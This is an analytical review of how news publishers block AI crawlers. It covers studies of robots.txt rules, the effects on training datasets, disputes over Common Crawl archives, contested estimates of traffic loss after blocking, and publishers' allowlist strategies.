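Among news sites, those that block AI bots are very different from those that don't, so losing 8% of the text matters more than it would if they were alike. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites from the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses outlets' political leaning and accuracy. They fetched each site's robots.txt from seven places around the world, in case it varied by region, and looked for rules against 63 AI bot names.

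Among the sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones fully refused at least one AI bot. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI bots, and misinformation sites fewer than one. About a quarter of the misinformation sites had no valid file. Among all working sites, including those without a valid file, the two shares were 58% and 7%.

Archived files show that the share of reputable sites blocking AI bots rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025. Most of the increase came within months after OpenAI announced GPTBot. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the whole period.

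Counting network-level blocking changes the gap. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under the names ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai and recorded which sites refused the requests.

| Sites that refused the request | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| As ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| As anthropic-ai | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Under both names | 16.9% | 9.8% |

Reputable sites were more likely to refuse both anthropic-ai, a name Anthropic has retired, and ClaudeBot, which is still in use. The two groups refused ClaudeBot at about the same rate. Only about 3% of the misinformation sites disallowed ClaudeBot in robots.txt, so many of them blocked it without a rule against it there. Their owners may not have chosen this, since a hosting or security service can block a bot on a customer's behalf. Among the sites that refused both names, 47% of the reputable ones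 had matching rules in robots.txt, compared with one of the 56 misinformation sites.

Popularity may also explain part of the gap in robots.txt rules. The reputable sites in the sample tend to be more popular, and popular sites have more staff and money to manage bots. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the popularity of the blocking sites in each group and concluded that popularity did not fully explain the gap. But they left out sites that don't block, so their comparison cannot show how often equally popular sites in each group block bots.

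Their closer look at the most popular misinformation sites is more useful. Thirteen such sites in the world's top 10,000 had a robots.txt file, and four of them (31%) fully blocked at least one AI bot. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general and about half the rate for reputable sites. Thirteen sites are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that popularity explains some, but not all, of the difference between misinformation and reputable sites.

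### Whether the mix of text has changed

The working sites on the study's list include about five reputable sites for each misinformation site. If every blocking site in the study used robots.txt to block the same bot, and the bot obeyed, the ratio among the sites still open to it would be about two to one. But Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training dataset, and they say they cannot link a site's rules to its presence in one.

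Bouchaud and Ramaciotti confirmed the pattern with ratings from the same organisation, finding that 55.4% of outlets with high factual standards refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low standards. They then examined training text directly by comparing the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. The share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

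This comes closest to direct evidence that blocking has changed training text, but it compares only two dates. Common Crawl may have visited different sites in 2025, or other kinds of pages may have become more common. Highly factual news was also a tiny part of the collection before anyone blocked AI bots.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report that the share of hyperpartisan content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left. Those percentages must refer to a smaller body of text than FineWeb, because hyperpartisan sites would otherwise supply nearly half of it.

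Educational quality did not decline by one automated measure. The share of FineWeb text that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu grew from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. But the scorer measures educational value, so it might not detect a loss of reliable news.

### Models trained with and without the blocked sites

Fan and colleagues tested the effect directly by training one model on the full FineWeb-Edu dataset and another on the version without the blocked sites. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The models were otherwise the same, so a difference in their scores should come from the missing text or from chance.

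On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on data that included the blocked sites averaged 42.5%, and the model trained without them averaged 42.8%. A third model, trained without another 1,158 news publishers to simulate the whole industry opting out, scored 42.6%.

The model trained without the blocked sites was weaker on some kinds of fact: information from tables and lists, and statements altered to mislead it. The second weakness is more relevant to the worry about misinformation, and Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. But the gaps were smaller in a later experiment with much longer training.

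That experiment began with a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded the blocked sites. Its training then continued for another 100 billion tokens, either still without those sites or with the largest ones on a single subject put back.

| Test | Blocked sites left out | Blocked sites on the subject put back |
|---|---|---|
| News: questions from Reuters articles | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| News: facts that change over time | 52.8% | 54.1% |
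| Medicine: questions from research papers | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Medicine: health and science claims | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| Science: school and introductory college questions | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Medicine was the only subject where results improved on both tests. The medical sites, such as WebMD and BioMed Central, also supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion from the news sites, so the result may partly reflect how much text was added back, not just its subject.

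Copies of news text on other sites help explain why the loss of news made so little difference. Fan and colleagues searched both versions of FineWeb-Edu for long passages that matched New York Times articles. Removing the blocked sites, including the newspaper's own, reduced the share of documents with a match only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches came from blogs and other sites that had republished Times text.

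These results may not carry over to the models behind commercial chatbots, which are far larger and retain more of their training text. The researchers used another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, to write 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about Times articles. Their model scored 28.9% when its training data included the blocked sites and 27.5% when it didn't. They describe this as a loss of specific knowledge, but a gap of 1.4 points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model's score had little room to fall. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 89.8% of the same questions correctly without being given the articles, so a model of that size could lose much more.

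The Apertus models are larger, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and were trained only on text that passed the January 2025 filter. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the models come close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, which shows that developers can respect opt-outs and still build a competent model. Measuring how much the filter reduced performance would require training a second 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered text.

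Blocking is most likely to remove obscure facts, because fewer sites carry them. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revised a test of such facts and dropped every question whose reference pages belonged to publishers that use AI opt-outs. That removed 809 of 2,664 questions, or 30.4%. Some of the answers surely appear on other sites, but this suggests that opt-outs cover a much larger share of rare knowledge than of web text in general.

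The claim that blocking makes chatbots' answers worse is therefore mostly inference. It assumes that bots obey the blocks, that developers have no other copies of the text, that they don't correct the balance by filtering or weighting their sources, and that chatbots don't make up the loss by searching the web. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In that audit, 28% of the answers that 11 leading models gave to prompts about known false claims contained false information. This is good evidence that models repeat falsehoods, but not that publishers' blocks are the cause. The direct evidence comes mainly from Fan and colleagues' small models, which showed little harm outside medicine.

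### Why a new block leaves old copies in place

Fan and colleagues and the Apertus team had to delete text from old crawls. Most developers who use such crawls don't do this. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, training collections that apply robots.txt rules at all typically use those in force on the day of the crawl. If a newspaper blocked CCBot in 2024, its articles can remain in all earlier crawls, and developers can train new models on them.

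Asking Common Crawl to remove the articles doesn't solve the problem. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes an investigation of the archive by Alex Reisner, published in The Atlantic in November 2025. Reisner found millions of paywalled articles there, which companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had been able to train on. The Atlantic also said that Common Crawl appeared to be lying to publishers about its activities.

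Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied lying to publishers and wrote that CCBot honours robots.txt, never logs in to a site and does not go behind paywalls. The two accounts of paywalled articles may differ partly over what counts as going behind a paywall. Some sites send the whole article and rely on code in the reader's browser to hide it, so a bot that doesn't run the code can collect the text without logging in.

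The reply largely supports the publishers' complaint about deletion. Skrenta explained that Common Crawl stores its archive in files that it cannot edit after publication without damaging them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools, but it does not change the old files. Skrenta also acknowledged that a "no captures" search result does not show what the archive holds, so publishers cannot use it to check whether their articles are gone.

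Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reported in June that Digital Content Next, a trade body for large American publishers, had sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop collecting the publishers' protected content and remove what it already had. Common Crawl's public register of opt-out requests includes the BBC, the Guardian and News Corp, and a single entry from another trade body covers more than 900 news sites.

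Developers can also get old articles from other places. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps past versions of web pages, though Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) describes how the Guardian and the New York Times have limited the Archive's access, largely because they fear that AI companies use its copies. Some companies sell scraped text, and *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) mentions an estimate of $1 billion for a content trading market that deceptive bots supply. Publishers also license articles directly to some developers.

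Text from a site that blocks AI training bots can still reach a training collection through a chatbot's users. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a site may block GPTBot but allow ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users. If the chatbot's owner then trains on users' conversations, the training data may include text from those pages.

### Whether it is too late to block

Anthony Katsur of IAB Tech Lab told publishers in London in January 2026 that "it is never too late to block". According to Tobitt, he reasoned that AI companies have to come back for new pages to keep their answers current. He also argued that no market for content will form while publishers give it away, so blocking now could help them charge later. IAB Tech Lab has an interest in that market because it is developing a system publishers could use to control AI companies' access to their content.

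By contrast, *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that opting out of training is ineffective once a model has learned from a work, and that a rights holder cannot opt out every copy anyway. Times articles remained in Fan and colleagues' filtered text, which supports the second point.

The two positions are compatible, because Katsur was talking mainly about live answers and the paper is about text that developers already have. Blocking now can keep new articles from training bots that obey the block, but it cannot remove articles already in a model or an archive.

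Katsur's argument is weaker when an AI company can get the same news elsewhere. GPT-5, for instance, could report much of the BBC's news while almost never citing the BBC. A publisher with exclusive reporting has more to gain from a late block than one whose stories appear on many other sites. A publisher whose main asset is its archive has the least to gain, unless it had already kept the bots out.

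## What blocking did to publishers' traffic

In the April 2026 version of their working paper, Zhao and Berman estimate that large news sites that blocked AI bots in 2023 lost about 7% of their weekly visits over the next six weeks. The evidence for this loss is fairly weak. Only one of their three data sources clearly shows it, smaller sites had no such drop, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

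The first version, from December 2025, reported much larger falls of 23% in all visits and 14% in visits by people. Those figures still circulate. Playwire's *How AI Crawlers Are Affecting News Publisher Ad Revenue*, for example, cites both alongside the finding that 79% of top news sites block a training bot. The April figures replace them and are the ones to quote.

### How the comparison works

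Zhao and Berman relied on a natural experiment because they could not choose which publishers blocked AI bots. Publishers began blocking at different times from mid-2023, so early blockers can be compared with sites that had not yet blocked or never did.

Comparing a site's traffic before and after a block is a poor way to measure the block's effect, because an election or a quiet summer can move news traffic by several percent. Difference-in-differences removes the changes that all the sites share. It takes the change in visits at the sites that blocked and subtracts the change over the same weeks at the sites that did not.

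Zhao and Berman used a version of this method by the economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna. It treats the sites that began blocking in the same week as a group, or cohort, and calculates an effect for each cohort in each later week:

```
ATT(g,t) =   E[ Y(i,t) − Y(i,g−1)  |  G(i,g) = 1 ]
           − E[ Y(i,t) − Y(i,g−1)  |  D(i,t) = 0, G(i,g) = 0 ]
```

Y(i,t) is the logarithm of visits to site i in week t, and E means an average. The first line is the average change in Y from week g−1, the last week before the block, to week t for the cohort that began blocking in week g. The second line is the same change for sites that were still not blocking in week t. ATT, the "average treatment effect on the treated", is the effect on the sites that blocked. Averaging over all cohorts and weeks gives the headline estimate.

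In an invented example, a newspaper has 10 million visits in the week before it blocks AI bots and 9.5 million six weeks later, a fall of 5%. Over the same weeks, a newspaper that does not block them goes from 8 million to 8.2 million, a rise of 2.5%. The changes in the logarithm of visits are −0.051 and +0.025, and the estimated effect is the difference, −0.076. The first newspaper therefore has about 7.3% fewer visits than if its traffic had grown at the same rate as the second's.

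The calculation only works if traffic at the two newspapers would have followed parallel trends without the block, which nobody can observe directly. Zhao and Berman found no significant difference in trend between the two groups in the 12 weeks before each block. This makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

### The sites and the visits

The main sample has 30 high-traffic sites. Zhao and Berman started from websites for which they had both traffic data and job postings, kept those with the official industry code for newspaper publishers, and removed the ones that did not belong, such as news aggregators. The sample still includes more than newspapers. Along with the New York Times, it has CNN, the BBC, ESPN, the video game site IGN and the celebrity site TMZ.

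Of the 30 sites, 24 blocked AI bots at some point and six never did. Zhao and Berman dated each block using copies of robots.txt in the HTTP Archive, a project that regularly records how websites are built. The main analysis runs from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to May 2024. It ends there because Google then launched AI Overviews, which could have reduced visits to both groups of sites.

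The traffic data came from three sources. SimilarWeb estimates a site's total visits worldwide. Semrush, a search marketing company, also estimates visits and splits them by how visitors arrived. Both totals may include some bots, so a block could lower them even if the site lost no readers. The third source, a panel run by the measurement company Comscore, avoids this problem because it records the desktop browsing of American households.

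### What the April version found

| Source of visit data | Estimate in log visits | 95% interval | The same in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −0.074 | −0.141 to −0.007 | 7.1% fall (13.2% fall to 0.7% fall) |
| Semrush | −0.069 | −0.145 to 0.007 | 6.7% fall (13.5% fall to 0.7% rise) |
| Comscore panel | −0.065 | −0.150 to 0.021 | 6.3% fall (13.9% fall to 2.1% rise) |

Only the SimilarWeb interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. PPC Land (2026) describes that result as significant at the 1% level, but a 95% interval that ends so close to zero is consistent with a significance level of about 3%.

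The three estimates are very similar, which PPC Land treats as a strength of the study. Their agreement makes it less likely that an error in one company's data produced the result. But all three cover the same sites in the same weeks, so if something else reduced visits to the blocking sites that autumn, such as a new paywall, it would show up in all three.

The Comscore estimate matters most to publishers because people, not bots, see advertisements and buy subscriptions. It is also the least certain of the three estimates. It is consistent with either a loss of one in seven readers or a small gain.

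The loss also seems to depend on the publisher's size. For the 50 largest publishers by Semrush traffic, the estimate is −0.069, significant only at the 10% level. For those ranked 51 to 100, it is −0.034 and not significant, and for those ranked 101 to 500, it is positive. The study therefore gives a regional newspaper no reason to expect a 7% loss.

### Why 23% became 7%

The estimated loss of total visits fell with each revision from December to April, and was 10% in the February 2026 version.

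| | December 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in total visits (SimilarWeb) | 23% | 10% | 7% |
| Fall in visits by people (Comscore) | 14% | Negative but "noisy" | 6%, not significant |
| Visits counted by | Month | Week | Week |
| Time covered after a block | Months, in data up to mid-2025 | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Compared with | Sites that blocked later | Sites that blocked later or never | Sites that blocked later or never |

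The December version left out sites that never blocked AI bots and compared blockers only with sites that blocked later, so the comparison group shrank each time another publisher added a blocking rule. Later versions put the excluded sites back, which makes the comparison steadier but makes the result depend heavily on six sites.

The longer period was probably a bigger problem. Zhao and Berman's December analysis included months after the launch of AI Overviews, and that version of the paper also found that news traffic fell by about 13% relative to large retail sites after August 2024. A general fall cancels out of the comparison only if it affects blockers and non-blockers equally. A six-week comparison leaves much less time for the two groups' traffic to diverge for unrelated reasons.

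A change unrelated to blocking at a single site could distort the average. The sample includes both businessinsider.com and insider.com, and Zhao and Berman's traffic tables show insider.com falling from 740 million visits in 2023 to about 20 million in 2024, probably because its publisher moved readers to businessinsider.com. The method averages logarithms of traffic, and a fall of that size is a change of about −3.6. If insider.com was one of the 24 blockers, it could have contributed around −0.15 to the average, more than half of the December estimate of −0.262. A six-week window would capture much less of such a change, unless the move coincided with the block.

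A little-noticed result in the December version casts doubt on the estimated losses. When Zhao and Berman extended the Comscore analysis to 500 news sites, the largest sites lost about 9% of their visits after blocking, but mid-sized ones gained about 60%, with an interval well above zero. A robots.txt rule can hardly have raised readership by 60%, so something else about those sites must have produced most of the estimated gain. A smaller distortion of the same kind could have produced the losses.

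Press coverage has not kept up with the revisions, although PPC Land reported both the 23% and the 7% figures. MediaPost's *Rolling Slowdowns* cited the December version for the claim that AI bots' crawling of news sites was one cause of publishers' traffic losses. Even that version doesn't support the claim, because Zhao and Berman estimated what happened after publishers blocked the bots and did not measure how crawling affects traffic.

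### The checks on the result

Zhao and Berman tested whether a change in a site's visits one week predicted a first block the next, and found no significant link in any of the three data sources. They were checking whether publishers had blocked AI bots because their traffic was already falling, in which case the blocks would not explain the decline.

They also ran three placebo tests, which apply the same method to made-up blocking dates. If the method finds a "loss" after a date on which nothing happened, it is probably picking up noise. Each test used 50 random sets of dates:

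- The first gave the real blockers false dates from the period before they blocked.
- The second gave false dates to the six sites that never blocked, and used no other sites.
- The third gave those six sites false dates again, but added the real blockers' earlier weeks to the comparison.

In the first and third tests, none of the 50 draws produced a fall as large as the real one, so the result is unlikely to be random week-to-week variation. The second test is much less informative because it had only six sites and its estimates were noisy. Some were negative, but none was significant. PPC Land wrote that no draw in any of the three tests produced a larger fall than the real one, but Zhao and Berman say this only about the first and third tests.

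Finally, they compared each blocker's robots.txt before and after the block to check whether the publisher had also changed its rules for search engines. Of the 24 blockers, 19 had made no other change to the file, and the other five had made minor edits that did not concern search engine crawlers. The publishers are therefore unlikely to have lost readers by accidentally blocking Googlebot.

None of these checks can detect another change that happened at the blocking sites at about the same time but did not appear in robots.txt. Zhao and Berman name paywall changes, site redesigns and new search strategies as possibilities. A publisher that has just decided to protect its articles from AI companies might well tighten its paywall in the same quarter, which would reduce visits.

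Seasonal traffic is another possible explanation for the apparent loss of visits. Most of the blocks came in the second half of 2023, and five of the 30 sites cover sport (ESPN, Sports Illustrated, CBS Sports, 247Sports and Fox Sports). Their audiences probably grow in September, when the American football season starts. If several of the six sites that never blocked were sports sites, their autumn rise would make the news sites that blocked appear to have lost visits. The placebo tests could not rule this out, because they used random dates spread over the whole period, which would not reproduce the overlap between the blocks and the football season.

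### Whether missing from AI answers could explain the loss

Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers lost traffic mainly because blocking reduced their brand exposure. In their explanation, a chatbot stops mentioning a publisher that blocks its bot, so people are reminded of the publisher less often and fewer go directly to its site. Zhao and Berman consider lost clicks on links in AI answers a less likely cause, because AI products sent publishers few visits at the time.

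ChatGPT sent news sites too few visitors for lost clicks to explain a 7% fall in traffic. SimilarWeb (2025) counted about 1 million visits from ChatGPT to news sites in the first five months of 2024, when most of the blocks were already in place. The 30 sites in the study had about 62 billion visits in total in 2023, so a 7% loss would be well over a billion visits in five months. Even if the ChatGPT figure covers only American visitors, the clicks were hundreds of times too few.

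Brand exposure is harder to measure, but the evidence is also against it as an explanation. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, studied the same kind of Comscore data for 2022 and 2023. Of 74,940 panel households that were online regularly, 2,041 (2.7%) used a chatbot in three consecutive weeks. If all of these households had stopped visiting the blocking sites, and had previously read as much news as everyone else, visits would have fallen by about 2.7%, less than half of Zhao and Berman's 6.3%.

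People who took up chatbots made over 20% fewer searches within months, but their visits to news sites did not change. Padilla and colleagues looked at news sites as a whole, so readers could have moved from blocking sites to others without affecting the total. The study's count of chatbot users also leaves out occasional users and anything people did on a phone. But these gaps would have to be very large to make up the difference.

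In 2023, a block could hardly have changed chatbots' answers within six weeks. Padilla and colleagues explain that almost all chatbots then answered from fixed training data, could not look up current pages and gave no links. A new rule against GPTBot therefore removed nothing from the model people were already using. The main exception was ChatGPT's "Browse with Bing" feature, which only paying users could turn on and which was unavailable between July and October 2023.

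Zhao and Berman cite one pattern in support of their explanation. According to PPC Land's account of the April version, the decline in news traffic before May 2024 was concentrated in direct visits, while visits from search held steady, as would be expected if news brands had weakened. But this decline was in news traffic generally and began in early 2023, months before the first publishers blocked AI bots, so it does little to explain the difference between publishers that blocked and those that did not.

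The timing of the loss also doesn't fit well with the idea that sites lose readers by staying out of AI answers. That loss should grow as more people use chatbots, but the estimated effect became statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks. The lost visits may have come back, or the estimates may only have become less precise further from the block. Neither would be evidence of growing damage to a publisher's brand.

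The loss of visits therefore has no convincing explanation yet. Some of it could be bots that stopped coming, at least in the SimilarWeb and Semrush totals, and some could be due to other changes at the same publishers. Blocking may also have reduced the number of human readers in a way nobody has identified. There is too little data to tell which of these explanations is right.

### What a block could cost in 2026

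Even an accurate estimate for 2023 would be a poor guide to 2026, because AI products now search the web and link to their sources. SimilarWeb counted about 1 million visits to news sites from ChatGPT in January to May 2024, and 25.2 million in the same months of 2025. The brand exposure that Zhao and Berman suggested is therefore more plausible now than it was in 2023.

A recent change to ChatGPT makes this even more plausible. SimilarWeb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* shows that the visits ChatGPT sends to websites of all kinds nearly tripled from 7 May 2026. The share of these visits that go to a site's home page rose from 26–32% to around 60%. SimilarWeb compares this to brand advertising, since people arrive at the front page instead of a particular article. News sites may not have gained as much as shops or software companies did.

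Chartbeat, which measures readership for publishers, found that chatbots still account for less than 1% of page views, even though page views from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year, according to Briefly's *AI sources like ChatGPT account for less than 1% of publishers' pageviews*. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports a similar share for large news publishers, using SimilarWeb data up to September 2025. SimilarWeb's figure excludes Google's AI Overviews, and Chartbeat's does not appear to include them.

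These shares give a rough upper limit on the direct loss of traffic. A publisher with average traffic would lose less than 1% of its page views if it lost every visit from every chatbot. Both figures seem to predate the change in May 2026, but even a tripling would raise the limit only to about 3%. In September 2026, *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) still described visits from generative AI as small compared with those from search. Any larger loss would have to come from people who see a publisher's name in an AI answer and later visit its site by another route. None of these companies measure such visits.

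Visits from AI platforms may also be worth less than other visits. According to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), Chartbeat found that news sites get more page views from AI platforms than any other kind of site does, but the lowest engagement per article. Readers seem to open an article to check a fact or get context and then leave.

How much traffic a publisher loses by blocking now also depends on which bot it blocks. In 2023, publishers mostly blocked OpenAI first, when chatbots had little other access for a block to remove. Because OpenAI now treats its bots separately, a publisher that blocks only GPTBot should lose few or no visits from ChatGPT, while one that blocks OAI-SearchBot loses most of them.

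ChatGPT's share of worldwide web traffic to generative AI products fell from roughly 76% to about 53% in a year, while Gemini's rose to more than a quarter, according to SimilarWeb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). Blocking only OpenAI therefore affects a shrinking share of the AI audience.

Publishers now find it harder to measure how blocking affects their own traffic than they did in 2023, because news traffic as a whole is falling. Abu-Fadel reports SimilarWeb data, published by Axios, showing that American visits to about 100 leading news sites fell by about 30% between November 2024 and August 2026. Starting in November 2024 exaggerates the trend somewhat, because a presidential election was held that month. Still, a publisher that blocked AI bots in 2025 and compared its visits a year later would probably have found a large drop even if the block had no effect.

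Nobody seems to have replicated Zhao and Berman's result or published a detailed critique of it, and the April version of their paper appears to be the latest. Other researchers are already building on the result. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) presents a theoretical model of how AI answers might reduce the supply of good web pages. It uses the finding that blocking reduces large publishers' traffic as one of its starting facts, without retesting it.

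Researchers could now run a better test. Reuters, Time and the Wall Street Journal rewrote their robots.txt files in 2026, when chatbots were searching the web and sending publishers measurable numbers of readers. Researchers could compare such sites with those that didn't change their rules, and could look separately at publishers that blocked search bots and those that blocked only training bots.

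## What publishers say about why they block, and what they do beyond it

Publishers that block AI bots mostly say that AI companies use their articles without paying and send few readers back. Those that let the bots in say they want to appear in AI answers, have signed a licensing deal, or doubt that a block works. Since late 2025, several large publishers have switched from blocking a list of named bots to blocking every bot they have not approved.

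Most of this evidence comes from what executives told the trade press. It shows fairly reliably what a company decided and how it explains the decision. It is weaker evidence that a block worked, because the executives rarely give figures and many are bargaining with AI companies that can read the same interviews. Small newsrooms appear in this coverage much less often than large publishers.

### Why publishers block

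Harry Clarkson-Bennett of the Telegraph told BuzzStream that publishers block AI bots "because there's almost no value exchange". He said AI companies won't pay for the articles their models learned from and don't design chatbots to send readers elsewhere, Tobitt reported. In addition to robots.txt, the Telegraph uses Akamai's services to keep AI bots away from its journalism, according to Akamai's *Protecting content while powering growth*.

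The Atlantic scores AI bots by the readers and subscribers they bring, according to Digiday's *Inside The Atlantic’s AI bot blocking strategy*. Its chief executive, Nick Thompson, said that at $80 per subscriber, 1,000 new subscribers from an AI company would be worth $80,000, but that some companies bring one or none. He weighs that income against helping a company build a competing product and losing leverage in licensing talks and lawsuits.

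The complaint about traffic fits the measurements, since chatbots account for less than 1% of news publishers' page views. At Bay City News, a local outlet in California, people clicked through from 0.7% of chatbot summaries, compared with 1.2% of the site's appearances in Google search, according to its technology project, Bay City News Labs. That gap is smaller than you would expect from the complaints. But a publisher can't see how often a chatbot shows a summary, so the 0.7% probably relies on an estimate, such as the number of bot visits.

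Other publishers describe blocking as a way to start negotiations. Nolly Evans, chief development officer at Dow Jones, told Deck that the company's rules signal to others that they "must negotiate and partner directly with us". Robert Thomson, who runs Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp, told CNBC that the company would try to persuade AI companies to pay and would sue those that didn't.

Anthony Katsur of IAB Tech Lab argues that a market for articles depends on scarcity. He suggested that publishers "link arms" and block all AI bots together, even if only for 72 hours. Bay City News Labs calls deciding whether to block a prisoner's dilemma, because publishers might all gain if everyone blocked, but each one that blocks risks losing visibility to competitors that stay open.

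The evidence that blocking leads to licensing deals is weak. Alphonse Hardel, who leads content licensing at Reuters, said in Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* that making scraping harder had helped the agency before. Reuters has licences with Microsoft and Meta, but its business was already selling news to other companies, so it might have won those deals anyway. Thompson said several AI companies contacted The Atlantic after he publicised its blocking, but Digiday reported that nothing came of the discussions.

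Some publishers also want to reduce the load on their servers. One AI bot tried to crawl The Atlantic's site 564,000 times in a week, or nearly once a second. Deck cites Known Agents figures that bots made about 34% of page views over 90 days across more than 5,000 randomly chosen websites. Only about 29% of those bots were related to AI, so a publisher that blocks just AI bots may still serve a lot of automated traffic.

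### Why others let bots in or remove a block

Politico's European edition redesigned its websites to make them easier for AI bots to read. In early 2024, Barber and Guaglione reported in *How 3 publishers are making their sites more/less habitable to AI crawlers* that Politico Europe's head of product wanted its articles to appear in search results and chatbot answers. This is easier for Politico Europe than for a fully paywalled site, because Politico Europe offers some articles free and hopes that some readers will later pay. Its owner, Axel Springer, had also signed a licence with OpenAI.

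The Washington Post at the time decided bot by bot whether to block, based partly on the likely effect on its search performance. Barber and Guaglione quote a consultant who says most publishers lack the staff for this and have to make a "gut-level decision".

By autumn 2025, some publishers that had blocked AI bots were having doubts. Digiday interviewed four executives at such companies for *Why some publishers are flipping their position on whether to block AI*. One said the company's search team had noticed more visits from chatbots and asked colleagues to stop blocking. The company now lets AI search bots in and redirects training bots through TollBit. Another, whose company had blocked every AI bot for two years, said it seemed "self-defeating" to block everything when there were things the company wanted people to see.

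None of the four gave traffic figures. The first executive assumed that most visits would come from chatbots within a few years, perhaps sooner. The current share is less than 1%, which gives that assumption little support.

Publishers may also stop blocking AI bots after licensing their content. Vox Media and The Atlantic removed their robots.txt rules against AI bots after signing deals with AI companies, according to UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers*. This does not necessarily mean they thought blocking was a mistake, and The Atlantic later blocked other companies' bots.

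Other sites have stopped blocking because it seemed useless. *Why I'm Giving Up on Blocking AI Bots (For Now)* (2026) appeared on Plagiarism Today, which had told its readers in August 2023 how to block ChatGPT. Two years later, the site's author noticed that ChatGPT was still reproducing its content, and guessed that OpenAI had obtained it from other sources, probably including the Internet Archive. The guess is plausible, because tests of AI answers have found several such indirect routes, but it rests on one person's observation of one site.

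*Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI* (Pachal, 2026) similarly argues that even larger publishers with plenty of money can't keep every AI bot out and should concentrate on what happens once a bot gets in. TollBit's chief executive has advised against blocking all bots, saying it encourages them to hide. TollBit makes money when bots pay to enter, so the advice suits its business. According to Playwire's *Should Publishers Let AI Bots Crawl Their Sites?*, a Microsoft executive also urged publishers to stop blocking, which would suit Microsoft because its AI products need pages to draw on.

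Broadcasters also worry about accuracy. The National Association of Broadcasters' *Automated Bot Crawling Management* (2026), a guide for American stations, lists lost referrals and the complexity of blocking systems among the drawbacks. It also mentions a broadcaster that faced protests at its station over inaccurate information wrongly attributed to its reporting. A publisher could take that case as a reason either to keep bots away or to make sure they can read the original story.

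All 70 publishers in the FT Strategies sample leave at least part of their site open to Googlebot, even those that fully block every AI bot on the firm's list. Digiday reports that publishers have begun to model their businesses without visits from Google, after the supply of advertising space on their sites fell by up to 40% in a year. Some executives concluded that they might restrict Google's access if the traffic it sends them fell far enough, but it has not yet fallen that far.

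### Allowlists at The Atlantic, Dow Jones, Reuters and Time

Four well-known publishers now let in only the bots they have approved.

| Publisher | Allowlist since | Bots it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| The Atlantic | Late 2025 | Those covered by a licence or bringing significant traffic |
| Dow Jones | May 2026 | More than 60 at the Wall Street Journal, including search engines' bots and three from OpenAI |
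| Reuters | May 2026 | Some from Amazon, Google, Bing, Yahoo and OpenAI, among others |
| Time | May 2026 | About 70, including bots from AI labs and social networks and those that keep its site running |

Dow Jones applies the policy to all its consumer news sites, including Barron's and MarketWatch. Evans told Deck that bots used to help people discover articles, but more of them now summarise or otherwise use the articles without an agreement.

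Reuters approves a bot if it offers a licence, traffic, a function the site needs or help in making money. Bots that belong to advertising systems count as helping it make money. Hardel accepts that robots.txt is not binding and says Reuters lacks the resources to monitor everything around its site. He sees the file mainly as a way to tell AI companies to get in touch. His colleague Phil Andraos added that a public list of approved bots makes it easier to identify the others as unauthorised.

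Time has a different commercial reason to allow many AI bots on its site. Mark Howard, its chief operating officer, told Digiday that the site gets heavy traffic from AI bots and that Time considers this traffic valuable. Time is developing a paid product that would advise brands on how to appear in AI answers.

Reuters said its traffic had not fallen, but it said this only about a month after the change. It had also spent two years working out which bots it could block without losing revenue. A publisher that copied the policy without that preparation might get a different result.

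Hardel also said the saving from serving fewer bots could almost cover the cost of a bot-blocking service, but he gave no amounts. Some of the saving probably comes from the server-level blocking that Reuters also uses, because a bot that ignores robots.txt costs as much to serve as before.

Southern doubts that allowlists will work as well for smaller publishers. Smaller publishers can refuse the same bots, but they give up visibility in AI products and may find that no AI company wants to negotiate with them.

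### Network-level blocking at People Inc. and Bay City News

When People Inc. began refusing all unapproved bots, the number of bot names it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. Its earlier blocklist had missed most of these names, but the increase doesn't measure how much scraping stopped, because thousands of them may make few requests and a scraper can change its name.

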